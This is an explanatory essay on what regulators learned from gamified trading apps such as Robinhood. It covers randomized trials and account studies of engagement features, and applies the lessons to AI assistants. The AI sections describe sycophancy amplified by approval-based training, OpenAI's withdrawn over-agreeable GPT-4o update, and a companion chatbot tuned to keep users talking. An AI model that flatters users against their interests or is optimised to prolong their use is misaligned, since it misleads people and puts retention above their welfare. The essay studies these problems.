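# What Regulating Gamified Trading Apps Teaches About Persuasive AI Assistants

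## How trading apps and AI assistants are built to hold attention

A commission-free brokerage app lets people buy and sell shares and other investments from a phone without paying a fee on each trade. The best known is Robinhood, an American company founded in 2013. From 2020 onward, securities regulators in several countries looked into whether such apps used game-like design to keep customers trading, because the companies often earned more when customers traded more.

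AI assistants raise a similar worry. They are conversational systems that run on large language models, which are programs that have learned to write from huge amounts of text. They include general chatbots such as ChatGPT and companion chatbots such as Replika, which play the part of a friend or partner. Developers often adjust these systems according to how much people like the replies or how long they keep chatting, but neither measures whether the replies helped anyone. People writing rules for assistants can draw on what happened when regulators tried to deal with trading apps.

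Regulators use the term digital engagement practices for features such as notifications, lists, rewards or animations that engage retail investors (ordinary people investing their own money) on a digital platform. Gamification, the use of game elements like points, badges or prize draws outside games, is one kind. IOSCO (2025), the international body of securities regulators, surveyed 30 authorities in 26 jurisdictions and reported that no jurisdiction had a legal definition of the practices. Working descriptions differ considerably in breadth. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refers to features "designed to engage" investors. The European Union's securities regulator includes features that engage them unintentionally, and the Dutch regulator counts every element of an online environment that could influence a consumer's behaviour. A rule with the SEC's wording would invite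 disputes about a feature's purpose. The Dutch wording would cover many harmless features, presumably including the colour of a button, and some useful ones, since IOSCO notes that the same techniques can teach people about investing.

### Who used the apps, and who paid for them

Much of what the public knows about Robinhood's early customers comes from the Massachusetts Securities Division's *Consent Order* (2024), which closed a state case against the company with a $7.5 million fine. Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the facts about its app and customers. For parts of the period the order covers, the median customer was about 31 years old and the median account held about $240. Roughly half the customers had never invested before. The company grew from about one million accounts in 2016 to about 13 million in May 2020.

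Many of these beginners could trade options. Robinhood approved about 71,744 Massachusetts residents for options trading during part of the period, and about two-thirds of them said they had limited or no investment experience.

An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price by a set date. Suppose a share costs $100, and a customer pays $2 a share, or $200 in all, for the right to buy 100 shares at $105 within the next month. If the share is at $110 when the option expires, the right is worth $5 a share, or $500, a 150 percent profit on a 10 percent rise in the share price. If the share is at only $104, the option is worthless and the customer loses the whole $200 despite correctly guessing that the price would rise. A customer with $240 could afford this option but only two of the shares. Outside the United States, trading apps often sell contracts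 for difference (CFDs) instead. A CFD is a bet on the price change of an asset that the customer never owns. It is leveraged, meaning that a small deposit exposes the customer to the gains and losses of a much larger position.

Robinhood charged no commission, so it made money in other ways, including payment for order flow. When a customer taps "buy", the app sends the order to a market maker, a firm that buys and sells all day and earns the small gap between its buying and selling prices. The market maker fills the order and pays the broker a share of the profit for sending it. Wendlandt (2023), writing for Massachusetts's highest court in *Robinhood Financial LLC vs. Secretary of the Commonwealth & another*, explained that a broker's revenue under this model depends on how many trades its customers make. The court added that the broker arguably has a reason to choose the market maker that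 pays it best over the one that gives customers the best price.

A customer who trades five times a day produces more than a thousand such payments a year, while one who buys a single fund and holds it for thirty years produces only one in all that time.

Trading still supplies most of Robinhood's revenue. According to EconoTimes' *Robinhood Sets Revenue Record as Third-Quarter Profit Falls 14%* (2026), transactions brought in $867 million of the company's $1.424 billion net revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about 61 percent. Options accounted for $399 million of that and ordinary shares for $121 million. A year earlier, transactions brought in $730 million of $1.27 billion. These transaction figures include cryptocurrency and bets on events such as elections as well as payment for order flow, but all of it comes from customers' trading. Customers also benefited from Robinhood's model,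 which the company says pushed other brokers to drop their commissions too. Wendlandt accepted that changes in the industry had opened the markets to more people.

In American law, a broker's duty to these customers depends on whether it advises them. An investment adviser gives ongoing advice and owes a fiduciary duty, which is a strict duty of care and loyalty. A broker traditionally carried out trades that customers had chosen and owed them less. In 2019 the SEC adopted a best-interest duty for brokers. When they make a recommendation to a customer, they owe a duty of care and must not put their own interests ahead of the customer's. Massachusetts went further and imposed a fiduciary duty on brokers who give advice.

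Robinhood maintained that it was a "self-directed" broker and made no recommendations. If a list of popular stocks does not count as a recommendation, it does not trigger the broker's duty. British law relies less on that trigger. The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, whether or not anyone has made a recommendation.

### The features in dispute

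The Massachusetts Securities Division listed the features one by one, which makes its order a handy catalogue.

| Feature | How it worked |
| --- | --- |
| "First List" | Stocks popular on Robinhood appeared on the home screen, among the first things a new customer might see |
| "Popular Lists" | Customers could browse lists drawn from other customers' trading, such as the "100 Most Popular" |
| Price alerts | The app notified certain customers of specific changes in the value of stocks they held |
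| "Top Movers" notification | After funding an account, certain customers got a one-time message that choosing stocks is hard, with a link to the stocks whose prices were changing most |
| "Popular Stocks" notification | Some customers got a one-time message for people who couldn't decide what to buy, with a link to the "100 Most Popular" |
| Confetti | Digital confetti fell from the top of the screen after a customer's first trade |
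| Scratch-off stock rewards | New customers rubbed the screen, as on a lottery ticket, to reveal a free share |
| Waitlist tapping | Customers tapped a picture of a debit card, up to 1,000 times a day, to move up the queue for a new product |

The lists and the two messages about them narrow the choice for someone who has just deposited money and doesn't know what to buy. Neither list has much to do with whether a stock suits that person. A "100 Most Popular" list shows what other customers are trading, and a stock can make a "Top Movers" list by falling sharply. The app uses confetti differently, to celebrate the act of trading before anyone knows whether the trade was a good one.

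Advertising for the scratch-off reward named Microsoft, Visa and Apple, though the chance of getting one of those shares was low. Existing customers could earn up to $500 a year in additional free stock by referring other people. The tapping game had no investment content. Customers who reached the daily limit saw a message saying they were "out of taps today" and should come back tomorrow, which encouraged them to open the app every day.

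Robinhood had dropped many of these features well before the settlement. It removed the confetti by March 31, 2021, the scratch-off ticket by April 5, 2021, and the two notifications that linked to lists by January 2022. Features like these are the obvious candidates for a design ban, a rule that forbids a named feature or technique whatever the firm's intent.

In InvestmentNews' *Robinhood to pay $7.5M to settle Massachusetts charges* (2024), a Robinhood spokesperson denied that any part of the app, past or present, was "gamified". The spokesperson added that the order concerned historical supervision and contained no finding that the features broke the rules or influenced customers for the worse. That reading of the order is mostly fair. In the passage that lists the features, the Massachusetts Securities Division faults Robinhood for running them without adequate supervisory procedures.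 The Division did conclude that the conduct as a whole, which included system outages and careless approval of options accounts, breached the state's standard on unethical or dishonest practices. But while the order reliably documents the features, it is weak evidence of how they affected anyone's trading.

### Tuning an assistant on approval

About 50 percent of American adults and 64 percent of teenagers used chatbots, according to a 2026 Pew survey cited in *AI Chatbots* (2026), a Virginia legislative report.

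AI developers shape an assistant's replies through training instead of writing them in advance, the way a designer at Robinhood wrote each notification. They start with a base model that has learned from a large body of text and show it examples of good answers. Its replies are then scored, and further training shifts the model toward replies that score well. Approval tuning means training or selecting a model by how much users or raters like its answers.

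The standard method begins with pairs. A person reads a prompt and two possible answers and picks the better one. The developer collects many such choices and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single number, its reward. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, where *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the rewards of answers A and B:

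$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on how far A's reward exceeds B's. The chance is 50 percent if the rewards are equal, 73 percent if A's is one point higher, and 88 percent if it is two points higher. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula doesn't include the reason for a choice, so an answer that raters picked because it was flattering can get the same reward as one they picked because it was correct.

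In the next step, the assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty limits how far the assistant drifts from its original behavior. A developer can instead leave the assistant unchanged, have it draft several replies each time, and send only the highest-scoring one.

The technical name for the method above is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its best-known side effect is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy more narrowly and measures it by how often a model endorses a false belief that the user states or implies in the prompt. Mistakes the model would make without any hint of the user's opinion don't count.

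They also worked out how the training stage can turn a small bias among raters into a large one in the model. A simplified version of their result, in which all agreeing replies earn one reward and all correcting replies another, goes like this:

$$\text{new odds of agreeing} = \text{old odds} \times e^{\beta \, (r(\text{agree}) - r(\text{correct}))}$$

β stands for how strongly the training favors high rewards. Suppose that before this stage the model agrees with a user's mistake half the time, and that raters who see one reply of each kind choose the agreeable one 62 percent of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that preference into a reward gap of about 0.5. With β at 1, the trained model agrees 62 percent of the time, the same rate at which raters chose the agreeable reply. With β at 4, it agrees 88 percent of the time. A model that was highly confident in the correct facts,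 and agreed only 1 percent of the time before this stage, would agree about 7 percent of the time with β at 4.

If raters reliably prefer to have their mistakes corrected, the gap has the opposite sign and training makes the model less sycophantic. Whether approval tuning causes sycophancy therefore depends on the raters. Shapira and colleagues tested a range of models and datasets and found that rewards favoured agreement on a substantial share of prompts. This is a reason to check each reward model, but it does not show that every assistant trained this way becomes sycophantic.

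*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI uses user approval both in training and when a new version is nearly ready. Training combines several signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. OpenAI then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The company had just withdrawn an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model for being too agreeable, and it acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

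### Tuning an assistant on engagement

The "usage patterns" in OpenAI's list are different evidence from the ratings. Engagement tuning means training or selecting a model by how much or how often people use it, which can favor behavior other than what users rate highly. An assistant that fixes a spreadsheet in one reply may earn a thumbs-up from a user who doesn't return until next week. A companion chatbot that answers "goodnight" with a plea to stay may get five more messages from someone who finds it irritating.

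Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, has been unusually open about designing for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an effort to make people talk longer and come back more often. The researchers took their training labels from users' behaviour instead of from paid raters. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message after it, and as a failure if the user left. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would be engaging by this measure. The chatbot then drafted four replies each time and sent the one with the highest predicted engagement.

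The team tested this system on live users against the same chatbot without the reward model. Users of the system with the reward model sent up to 70 percent more messages per conversation. Retention, the share of new users who were still coming back over the following month, rose by more than 30 percent. Training the reward model on more data improved results, and a small one trained on 24 million examples lengthened conversations by about 50 percent.

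The underlying model was weak by present standards, and the company evaluated its own product. The experiment still shows how little engagement tuning requires. Chai's engineers only had to record when people stopped talking to the chatbot, without deciding what would keep them talking or changing the chatbot's parameters.

Irvine and colleagues also built labels from star ratings and from a button that asks for a different reply, so one system can use both approval and engagement. None of their measures shows whether a user was better off afterwards. People who open an app for entertainment may roughly want a longer conversation, but length is a much worse proxy when someone wants help with a debt or a diagnosis.

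It is harder to establish how far general assistants are tuned in this way. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post, argues that retention is probably the main thing companies monitor in live tests, because helpfulness is harder to measure and further removed from quarterly earnings. This is an inference about incentives, but some reporting supports the concern. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and found that the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important yardstick at the company by April 2025. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement" and says that people come back because ChatGPT is useful. That must be true of some users, but a return rate alone cannot distinguish them from those who come back for the flattery.

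### Fixed features and fresh text

Some of what holds a user's attention in a chatbot is ordinary interface design, which a regulator could list much as Massachusetts listed the confetti. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, has drawn up a taxonomy of 37 "dark patterns" for chatbots, meaning designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make (CDT, 2026). One group covers default settings that collect and keep as much of the user's data as possible. The taxonomy mostly describes how each pattern could appear and what it might do to people, rather than documenting harm that has occurred.

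The conversation itself is harder to deal with. Robinhood's features were visible and broadly the same for everyone who got them, though the two notifications about lists went only to some customers, and IOSCO treats customisation as a common element of digital engagement practices. But a notification had fixed wording, so Massachusetts officials could quote it in an order years later, including the emoji, and Robinhood could delete it.

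An assistant writes new persuasion in each conversation, based on what the user has just said. If the user asks the same question again, the wording changes and the flattery may be missing. A single transcript, good or bad, therefore proves little about the product. An investigator would need to measure a rate, such as how often the assistant endorses a false belief, across a large sample of conversations, or else get access to the reward that the developer trained it on. Users see neither the rate nor the reward on their screens.

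## Testing whether a trading-app feature changes what customers do

Before restricting a feature of a trading app, a regulator needs to know whether it changes what customers do. Comparing the customers of different apps can't establish this. *Digital engagement practices* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 survey by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) of 3,000 users of five trading apps. People on the apps with more of the worrying features traded more often and were more likely to buy products that may have been too risky for them. The features might have caused this, or people who already liked to trade might have chosen those apps.

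This kind of self-selection can have a large effect. In *Trading Gamification and Investor Behavior*, Chapkovski, Khapko and Zoican ran a randomized online experiment with gamified and plain trading platforms. They attributed about 70 percent of the difference in trading to differences between the people who preferred each platform, and 30 percent to the design. A regulator who attributed the whole difference to the design would have overstated its effect more than threefold.

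Regulators in Ontario and Britain avoided the problem by building their own trading apps and randomly assigning people to different versions. With enough participants, keen and cautious traders are spread evenly across the versions. If people who see a feature trade more than people who don't, the feature is the likely cause.

### Ontario's points and popular stocks

For its *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022), the Ontario Securities Commission (OSC) ran an experiment with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies psychology to public policy. They recruited 2,430 Canadians, a little over half of whom already held investments. Each participant got $10,000 of play money to divide among six invented stocks, whose prices followed the real histories of small technology companies. Participants could buy and sell at no cost in each of seven simulated weeks.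 They received about $1 for taking part and up to $1.70 more depending on their final balance, which gave them some reason to trade carefully.

About a third of the participants used a plain app. Another third earned 100 points for every purchase or sale, and 1,200 points were worth one cent. Even someone who traded every stock every week would have earned less than eight cents from points. The rest saw a list of the week's three "top traded" stocks.

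People with the plain app made 18.4 trades on average, and people whose app awarded points made 25.5. After adjustment for age, income, investing knowledge and other differences, the estimated increase was 39 percent, or about seven trades, give or take about two. Seven trades earned 700 points, worth just over half a cent. The money can hardly have been the attraction, and a rule that exempted rewards below some small cash value would miss this feature.

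The list of top-traded stocks had no detectable effect on how much people traded, but it affected what they traded. The listed stocks made up 50 percent of trading value in the group that saw the list, compared with 44 percent in the group that used the plain app. The OSC describes this rise of six percentage points as people being 14 percent more likely to trade those stocks, which sounds larger. The researchers classed the result as exploratory because it went beyond the questions they set out to answer.

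Neither feature made people's holdings less diversified across stocks, and all three groups finished with average balances of about $12,400 to $12,500. These similar balances are weak evidence that the extra trades were harmless, because with free trading and only seven weeks of price movements, the trades had little chance to cost anyone money.

### Ontario's social features

*Gamification Revisited*, a 2024 follow-up from the OSC, put 3,509 people through much the same simulation. This time some participants saw a feed of invented posts by other traders, such as one saying that a stock "has been killing it". Others saw a table of how many users had bought and sold each stock, or the weekly trades of a "high performing" user, which they could copy by hand. Another group saw a leaderboard that ranked their weekly returns against other people's. The feed, the table and the copyable trades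 all promoted the same stocks each week, and the researchers measured how much of people's trading went into those stocks.

The share of trading in promoted stocks was 12 percent higher with the feed than with the plain app, and 18 percent higher with copy trading. The table of buyers and sellers had no effect. The researchers suspect this is because copying a stated dollar amount takes less thought than interpreting the table, but they didn't test that explanation. They also think they underestimated the effect of real copy trading, which can run automatically.

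The researchers had predicted that all four features would make people trade more often, but none did. People with the leaderboard made 2.5 fewer trades than people with the plain app, a drop of 14 percent. When the researchers looked for a reason, they found that participants near the top and bottom of the rankings traded less than those in the middle. But rank was not randomly assigned. Someone who puts everything into one volatile stock and leaves it alone is likely to finish near the top or the bottom, so trading infrequently may have led to the extreme rankings rather than resulted from them.

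These failed predictions are a good argument for testing. A regulator who banned this leaderboard to prevent overtrading would have removed a feature that reduced trading.

### Britain's test, with a fee and something else to do

People who spend time on a trading app give up other activities, and they often pay to trade. The FCA's experiment included both the lost time and the trading fees. Gathergood and colleagues collected complete results from 9,140 people, about half of whom used trading apps. About 15 percent of those who started dropped out, but at similar rates in every version.

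Each participant received 10,000 "experimental pounds", worth 50 pence in real money, and divided it among nine products. Three were low-risk funds whose prices varied about as much as a stock market index, three were medium-risk company shares, and three were high-risk shares whose prices varied like a cryptocurrency's. Participants then traded for five minutes, with each minute representing a year. Every product had the same expected return of 4 percent a minute.

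Participants could switch at any time to a typing task, which paid one penny for each short string of letters and numbers copied correctly. Their investments kept moving while they typed. Every trade after the initial allocation carried a fee of 2 percent of its value. The researchers told people about the fee before this stage but, like some real apps they had seen, did not highlight it after each trade. Since prices moved unpredictably and no product had a better expected return than another, the best plan was to invest everything at the start, leave it alone and spend the five minutes typing. A feature that led people to trade more was therefore moving them away from the best plan, a benchmark that Ontario's researchers lacked.

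The researchers gave each person either the plain app or the same app with one added feature:

- **Flashing prices** flickered green when they rose and red when they fell, with arrows.
- **Notifications** popped up every 15 seconds with news of price movements, even on the typing screen. They covered only the medium-risk and high-risk products.
- **The leaderboard** showed the best traders from an earlier pilot and how the participant compared with them.
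- **Points and a prize draw** gave people 1,000 points at the start and a 70 percent chance of 1,000 more with each purchase. More points meant a better chance of winning £10, but with so many participants the draw was worth only about 0.1 pence to each.

The table shows the average result with the plain app and the change with each feature. "None clear" means chance could easily explain the difference.

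| Measure | Plain app | Flashing prices | Notifications | Leaderboard | Points and prize draw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of trades | 13.6 | None clear | +1.5 (11%) | None clear | +1.6 (12%) |
| Shares bought | 150 | None clear | +11.4 (8%) | +8.6 (6%) | +9.8 (7%) |
| High-risk share of trades | 36% | None clear | +3.5 points | None clear | +2 points |
| High-risk share of final holdings | 30% | None clear | None clear | None clear | None clear |
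| Strings typed | 15.1 | −1.1 (8%) | −3.8 (25%) | −2.2 (15%) | −3.1 (20%) |

All four features reduced typing, including the two that did not clearly raise the number of trades. People with the prize draw gave up about 3 pence of typing income for a draw worth a tenth of a penny. Counting only trades would have missed the harm from flashing prices, which reduced people's typing income by 8 percent. People who saw flashing prices also opened the information on risk and past performance about 10 percent less often. The other three features did not change how often people opened it, so any extra time people spent on the app did not go into studying the products.

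Part of the 25 percent drop in the typing result may come from people losing their place rather than deciding to go back and trade, because the notifications appeared on the typing screen. That interruption would still be a drawback of the feature, but a different one from drawing people back to trading.

The lost typing income was also much larger than the cost of the extra trades. Across all participants, each additional trade was associated with a return about 0.11 percentage points lower. At that rate, the extra trades that notifications prompted would have cost a participant less than a tenth of a penny, compared with almost 4 pence in lost typing income. This comparison is rough because people who trade a lot also differ from other people in other ways.

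The researchers found no effect on investment returns, but that is not evidence that the features were harmless. Returns with the plain app averaged 22.3 percent, with a standard deviation of almost 29 percentage points, while the expected loss from 1.5 extra trades was about 0.16 points. The FCA would have needed well over a hundred times as many participants to have a fair chance of detecting a loss that small.

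The null result on the riskiness of final holdings is more informative. Notifications and the prize draw moved trading toward risky products but did not clearly make people's portfolios riskier, probably because people both bought and sold more of these products. No feature clearly changed diversification either.

Some effects differed greatly between groups. The researchers asked three standard questions about interest, inflation and diversification, and classed anyone who got at most one right as having low financial literacy. In that group the leaderboard raised the number of trades by roughly 28 percent, compared with about 1 percent among everyone else. Flashing prices also affected that group more. Women responded more than men to notifications (roughly 17 percent more trades, against 5 percent) and to the prize draw (18 percent, against 6 percent). Among people under 35, every feature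 except flashing prices led to riskier final holdings.

### Why Ontario's effect was three times as large

Awarding points raised trading by 39 percent in Ontario and 12 percent in Britain. Gathergood and colleagues suggest that the 2 percent fee on each trade may explain the smaller British effect, which makes sense because fees discourage needless trades.

But the two trials differed in other ways. Ontario's participants always earned points when they bought or sold, and each point had a tiny, fixed cash value. British participants had a 70 percent chance of earning points when they bought and earned none when they sold, and the points only improved their odds in a draw. They could also earn money by typing, whereas Ontario's participants could only trade, and had a new chance to do so every simulated week. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap. To isolate the fee's effect,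 a regulator would have to randomize the fee along with the feature, so that some participants with points paid a trading fee and others didn't.

Ontario's test was more like a commission-free app such as Robinhood because trading was free. Britain's test was more realistic in giving participants a competing task, since people with phones always have something else to do. Neither percentage is a good forecast for a real app.

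A five-minute simulation also leaves out most of what worries regulators. It can't show whether customers make a habit of a prize draw over six months or get bored with it after a week, and people behave differently with their savings than with 50 pence. Gathergood and colleagues add that they tested each feature alone, while real apps combine several. They also could not see whether such features persuade people to open an account, deposit more money or take on more leverage.

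### Badges and confetti

Neither regulator tested the confetti that made Robinhood notorious, but Chapkovski and colleagues found that confetti and achievement badges together raised trading volume by 5.17 percent on average. People with lower financial literacy were more likely to prefer a platform with these features. In an earlier version of the study, which Gathergood and colleagues cite, trading rose by 12.5 percent among participants who said they liked such designs.

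Gathergood and colleagues also describe a laboratory experiment for the French markets regulator, in which bursts of confetti and encouraging messages had no effect on risk-taking. Badges did have an effect. People put more into the risky asset if they could earn a badge for a risky portfolio, and more into the safe asset if the badge was for a safe one. So although confetti drew far more public attention than points for trading, the evidence against it is weaker.

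### Notifications on real apps

Notifications are easier to study outside the laboratory because they arrive at a known moment. Robinhood automatically alerted customers when a stock they owned or were watching rose or fell 5 percent in a day. Moss (2022), in *How Do Brokerages' Digital Engagement Practices Affect Retail Investor Information Processing*, examined about 279,000 such occasions between 2017 and 2020. In the 15 minutes after an alert, trades by ordinary investors rose by at least 25 percent. Stocks that had gone up drew about eight trades on top of the usual 29.

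A 5 percent price movement could attract traders even without an alert. To account for this, Moss looked at professional investors, who would have seen the price but not Robinhood's message, and subtracted the change in trading predicted from their behavior. Moss also checked what happened at 4 percent, where Robinhood sent no alert, and during Robinhood outages. The results supported the view that the alert itself attracted traders.

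Moss had no access to customers' accounts, so the study identified ordinary investors' trades by the fractions of a cent in public price records. These included trades by customers of other brokers, who did not get the alerts, so the percentage increase among Robinhood's customers was probably larger. But a jump within 15 minutes may include trades that people would have made later that day anyway.

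After alerts about a price rise, 75 percent of the extra trades were sales, and after alerts about a fall, 83 percent were purchases. Moss takes this as a sign that customers were responding to the price news as well as to the interruption. After the alerts, ordinary investors as a group were neither meaningfully better nor worse informed, judged by how well their trades predicted the next week's returns.

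In the doctoral thesis *Fast-Thinking Attention and the Disposition Effect*, Glaze finds that Robinhood's notifications strengthen investors' tendency to sell stocks that have gone up and keep those that have gone down, which can reduce their returns. Chapkovski and colleagues found that people with accurate beliefs about the market learned from notifications about price trends, while people with mistaken beliefs became more set in their mistakes.

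Notifications can also affect how much risk people take. *Attention Triggers and Investors' Risk-Taking* (Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam, 2020) used the trading records of a broker that sent standardized messages about stocks. It used a difference-in-differences method, comparing the change in risk-taking among investors who received a message with the change among similar investors who did not. According to the OSC, trades that followed a message carried an average of 19 percentage points more leverage. For a customer with a $100 deposit, that might mean a position of $519 instead of $500. The increase was largest among men, younger people and less experienced investors. In the British experiment, notifications affected women more, but the researchers counted trades rather than measuring leverage.

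In *Push to Read and Trade*, Chen studied an app where a technical fault kept about 7 percent of notifications from reaching customers. Customers who missed a notification could still come across the same news, so comparing them with customers who received it separates the effect of the message from the effect of the news. Chen's preliminary results indicate that receiving a notification made people spend longer reading news and click on more stocks.

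Firms could run better tests than any of these because they can randomly assign a feature to real customers and track their behavior for months. The OSC urges regulators to collect such data from firms and urges firms to do more of this testing.

### Choices that decide what a test finds

Changing the outcome measure can often change the answer an experiment gives. In Britain, the leaderboard did not clearly raise the number of trades, but people who had it bought 6 percent more shares. Gathergood and colleagues had named the number of trades as a main outcome before they began and added the count of shares only after seeing the first results, so they put less trust in the finding about shares. A regulator who expects to defend a rule in court should also name its main outcome in advance, and should choose one that matters to customers. Lost typing income was itself a cost, whereas more trades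 are only a warning sign, and showing that people lost money usually takes account records.

The comparison group matters just as much. Both regulators compared each feature with an app that had none of the features, which is the right test for deciding whether to ban one. Testing whether notifications should be less frequent would require comparing two schedules. A plain trading app is easy to build because the app still works without confetti. A chatbot has no obvious plain version, since the flattery and the answer can come in the same sentence.

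The simulation's fees and competing activities should match those of the product under investigation. If an app charges nothing per trade, a 2 percent fee in the simulation will probably make the app's features look weaker than they are. The features will probably look too strong if participants have nothing to do but trade. Where the regulator isn't sure what customers face, it can test both conditions.

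Testers are most likely to find false effects when they compare subgroups. Gathergood and colleagues compared the effects of four features across six characteristics (literacy, financial resilience, gambling-like behavior, gender, age and income) for two outcomes, which makes 48 comparisons. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce two or three "significant" differences. They found nine, so some are probably real.

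Four of the nine are findings that under-35s' holdings responded more than older people's, one for each feature. These look less convincing on inspection because all four rely on the same small group of young people who used the plain app, and that group happened to hold less risky portfolios than older participants did. If that difference was a fluke, it would make all four features appear to increase young people's risk-taking, even flashing prices, which had no other effect on risk. The finding about leaderboards and low financial literacy does not show this pattern and held up when the researchers adjusted for age and gender, but it rests on only about 230 people in each group. A new trial could recruit more people with low financial literacy and name that one comparison in advance.

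## Showing that customers were harmed

The simulated-app trials showed that some features make people trade more, but people can trade more without ending up worse off. A customer who puts $50 into an index fund every week makes 52 trades a year and is investing sensibly. On a commission-free app, the main cost of trading is usually the spread, the gap between the price customers can buy at and the lower price they can sell at. If the spread is 0.1 percent, someone who sells and replaces a $1,000 portfolio ten times in a year loses about $10.

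To show that a feature harmed customers, a regulator has to find out how much they gained or lost and estimate how much they would have gained or lost without the feature. The regulator can get the actual figures from account records, but the estimate is much harder to make because there is no record of what customers would otherwise have done.

### What British account records showed

The FCA collected the records of a random sample of customers from several of Britain's largest trading apps. *Playing the market* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 176,000 accounts that had held more than £100 at some point. The records covered seven months between November 2021 and November 2022. The researchers matched about 107,000 of the accounts to credit files, which let them estimate each customer's after-tax income and see serious debts.

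They then sorted the apps by how many digital engagement practices each one used.

| | Low: 0–1 features | Medium: 2–4 features | High: 5 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median age | 40 | 33 | 34 |
| Median peak portfolio | £13,348 | £852 | £1,255 |
| Median trades per month | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Median time on the app per month | 12 minutes | 13 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Customers with a large loss | 7% | 4% | 10% |
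| Did the apps sell CFDs or cryptoassets? | No | No | Some did |

The median customer of a high-feature app made seven times as many trades as the median customer of a low-feature app, but this was still only about five trades in seven months, compared with one or none. The heavy trading came from a minority. About 16 percent of customers on high-feature apps averaged ten or more trades a month, compared with 1.2 percent on low-feature apps.

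Gathergood and colleagues counted a customer's loss from selling investments as large if it exceeded 2 percent of the customer's income for the period. For someone on the sample's median income, that was about £426. After they adjusted for age, gender and how long the account had been open, large losses were 4.8 percentage points more common on high-feature apps than on low-feature ones.

This comparison may even make the high-feature apps look better than they should, because their customers had much less money to lose. A customer with the median income and portfolio for a high-feature app would have had to lose about 31 percent of the portfolio to suffer a large loss, compared with about 4 percent on a low-feature app.

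Large losses did not rise steadily with the number of features. After the same adjustment, they were 1.6 points less common among customers of medium-feature apps than among customers of low-feature apps. The researchers suggest that small portfolios helped keep the losses down, but portfolios on the high-feature apps were nearly as small, and large losses were common on those apps. A more obvious difference is that no medium-feature app in the sample sold CFDs or cryptoassets.

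When Gathergood and colleagues also accounted for whether each customer had used those products, the 4.8-point gap in large losses shrank to 0.8 points. Using CFDs was associated with an increase of about 10 points in large losses. The gap in returns on investments that customers had sold, which had been 1.3 percent of income, almost disappeared. The researchers concluded that trading in CFDs and cryptoassets could account for nearly all the underperformance on high-feature apps.

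CFDs produce large losses because they are leveraged. The median position in the sample had leverage of 10 to 1, so a customer put down £100 to control £1,000 of an asset. Customers opened 40 percent of positions at 20 to 1, where a 5 percent price move against them can wipe out the whole stake.

Cryptoassets had little effect on the measure of large losses, which ignores losses on investments that customers still held. On those unsold investments, using cryptoassets was associated with returns that were lower by 11.8 percent of income. This result depends heavily on the period studied, when the crypto market did badly. If the FCA had collected its records during a crypto boom, the high-feature apps might have looked good for their customers.

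### Features, products or customers

These results could mean that the features steered people toward risky products, which lost them money. They could also mean that some apps sold risky products to people who wanted them, and the features made little difference.

Accounting for which products customers bought doesn't settle how much harm the features caused. If a notification about Bitcoin persuades a customer to buy some and the price falls, a comparison that removes the effect of cryptoassets also removes the harm done by the notification. But if the customer joined the app to buy Bitcoin, a comparison that leaves cryptoassets in attributes to the notification a loss that would have happened anyway. The features might be responsible for the full 4.8 points if they entirely explain why customers bought different products, but for 0.8 points or less if they didn't steer those choices at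 all, since even that remainder could reflect the kind of people who choose high-feature apps.

Some evidence supports the claim that trading apps steer customers toward riskier trades. In the FCA's simulated-app trial, notifications and a prize draw shifted participants' trades toward high-risk products, but did not clearly shift their final holdings. Arnold and colleagues found that push messages led real customers to take on more leverage. Those customers were already trading CFDs, however, so the finding doesn't show that messages lead cautious investors to start trading them.

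*Smart(Phone) Investing?* (Kalda, Loos and colleagues, 2021) makes a useful comparison between trades that the same investor made in the same month on a smartphone and on other platforms, using records from two German banks. On their phones, people bought more risky, lottery-type assets, which offer a small chance of a large gain. The assets they bought by phone also had lower Sharpe ratios, meaning that they returned less for the risk involved. Investors did not offset these purchases with safer ones elsewhere.

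That largely rules out differences between customers as the explanation. It still doesn't show that confetti or prize draws caused the result, because Kalda and colleagues found evidence against digital nudges mechanically driving it. Having a brokerage account on a phone may be enough, or people may reach for the phone when they already feel like gambling.

The most useful evidence would come from an app that sells CFDs and withholds a feature from a random group of new customers. The firm could then track how many people in each group open a CFD position, how much leverage they use and how much they lose. If the feature raised the share of customers with large losses from 9 to 10 percent, a test with about 13,500 people in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. A big app could easily recruit that many. The FCA asked the firms for the results of any such tests,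 and none had run one by the end of 2022.

Better records would also help. Gathergood and colleagues asked for data on customers' attitudes to risk, but the firms collected little personal information and recorded it inconsistently, so the researchers could not tell whether a customer who lost £1,000 on a CFD had knowingly gambled or had wanted something safe. A regulator could fix this fairly cheaply by making every firm ask the same few questions when a customer opens an account.

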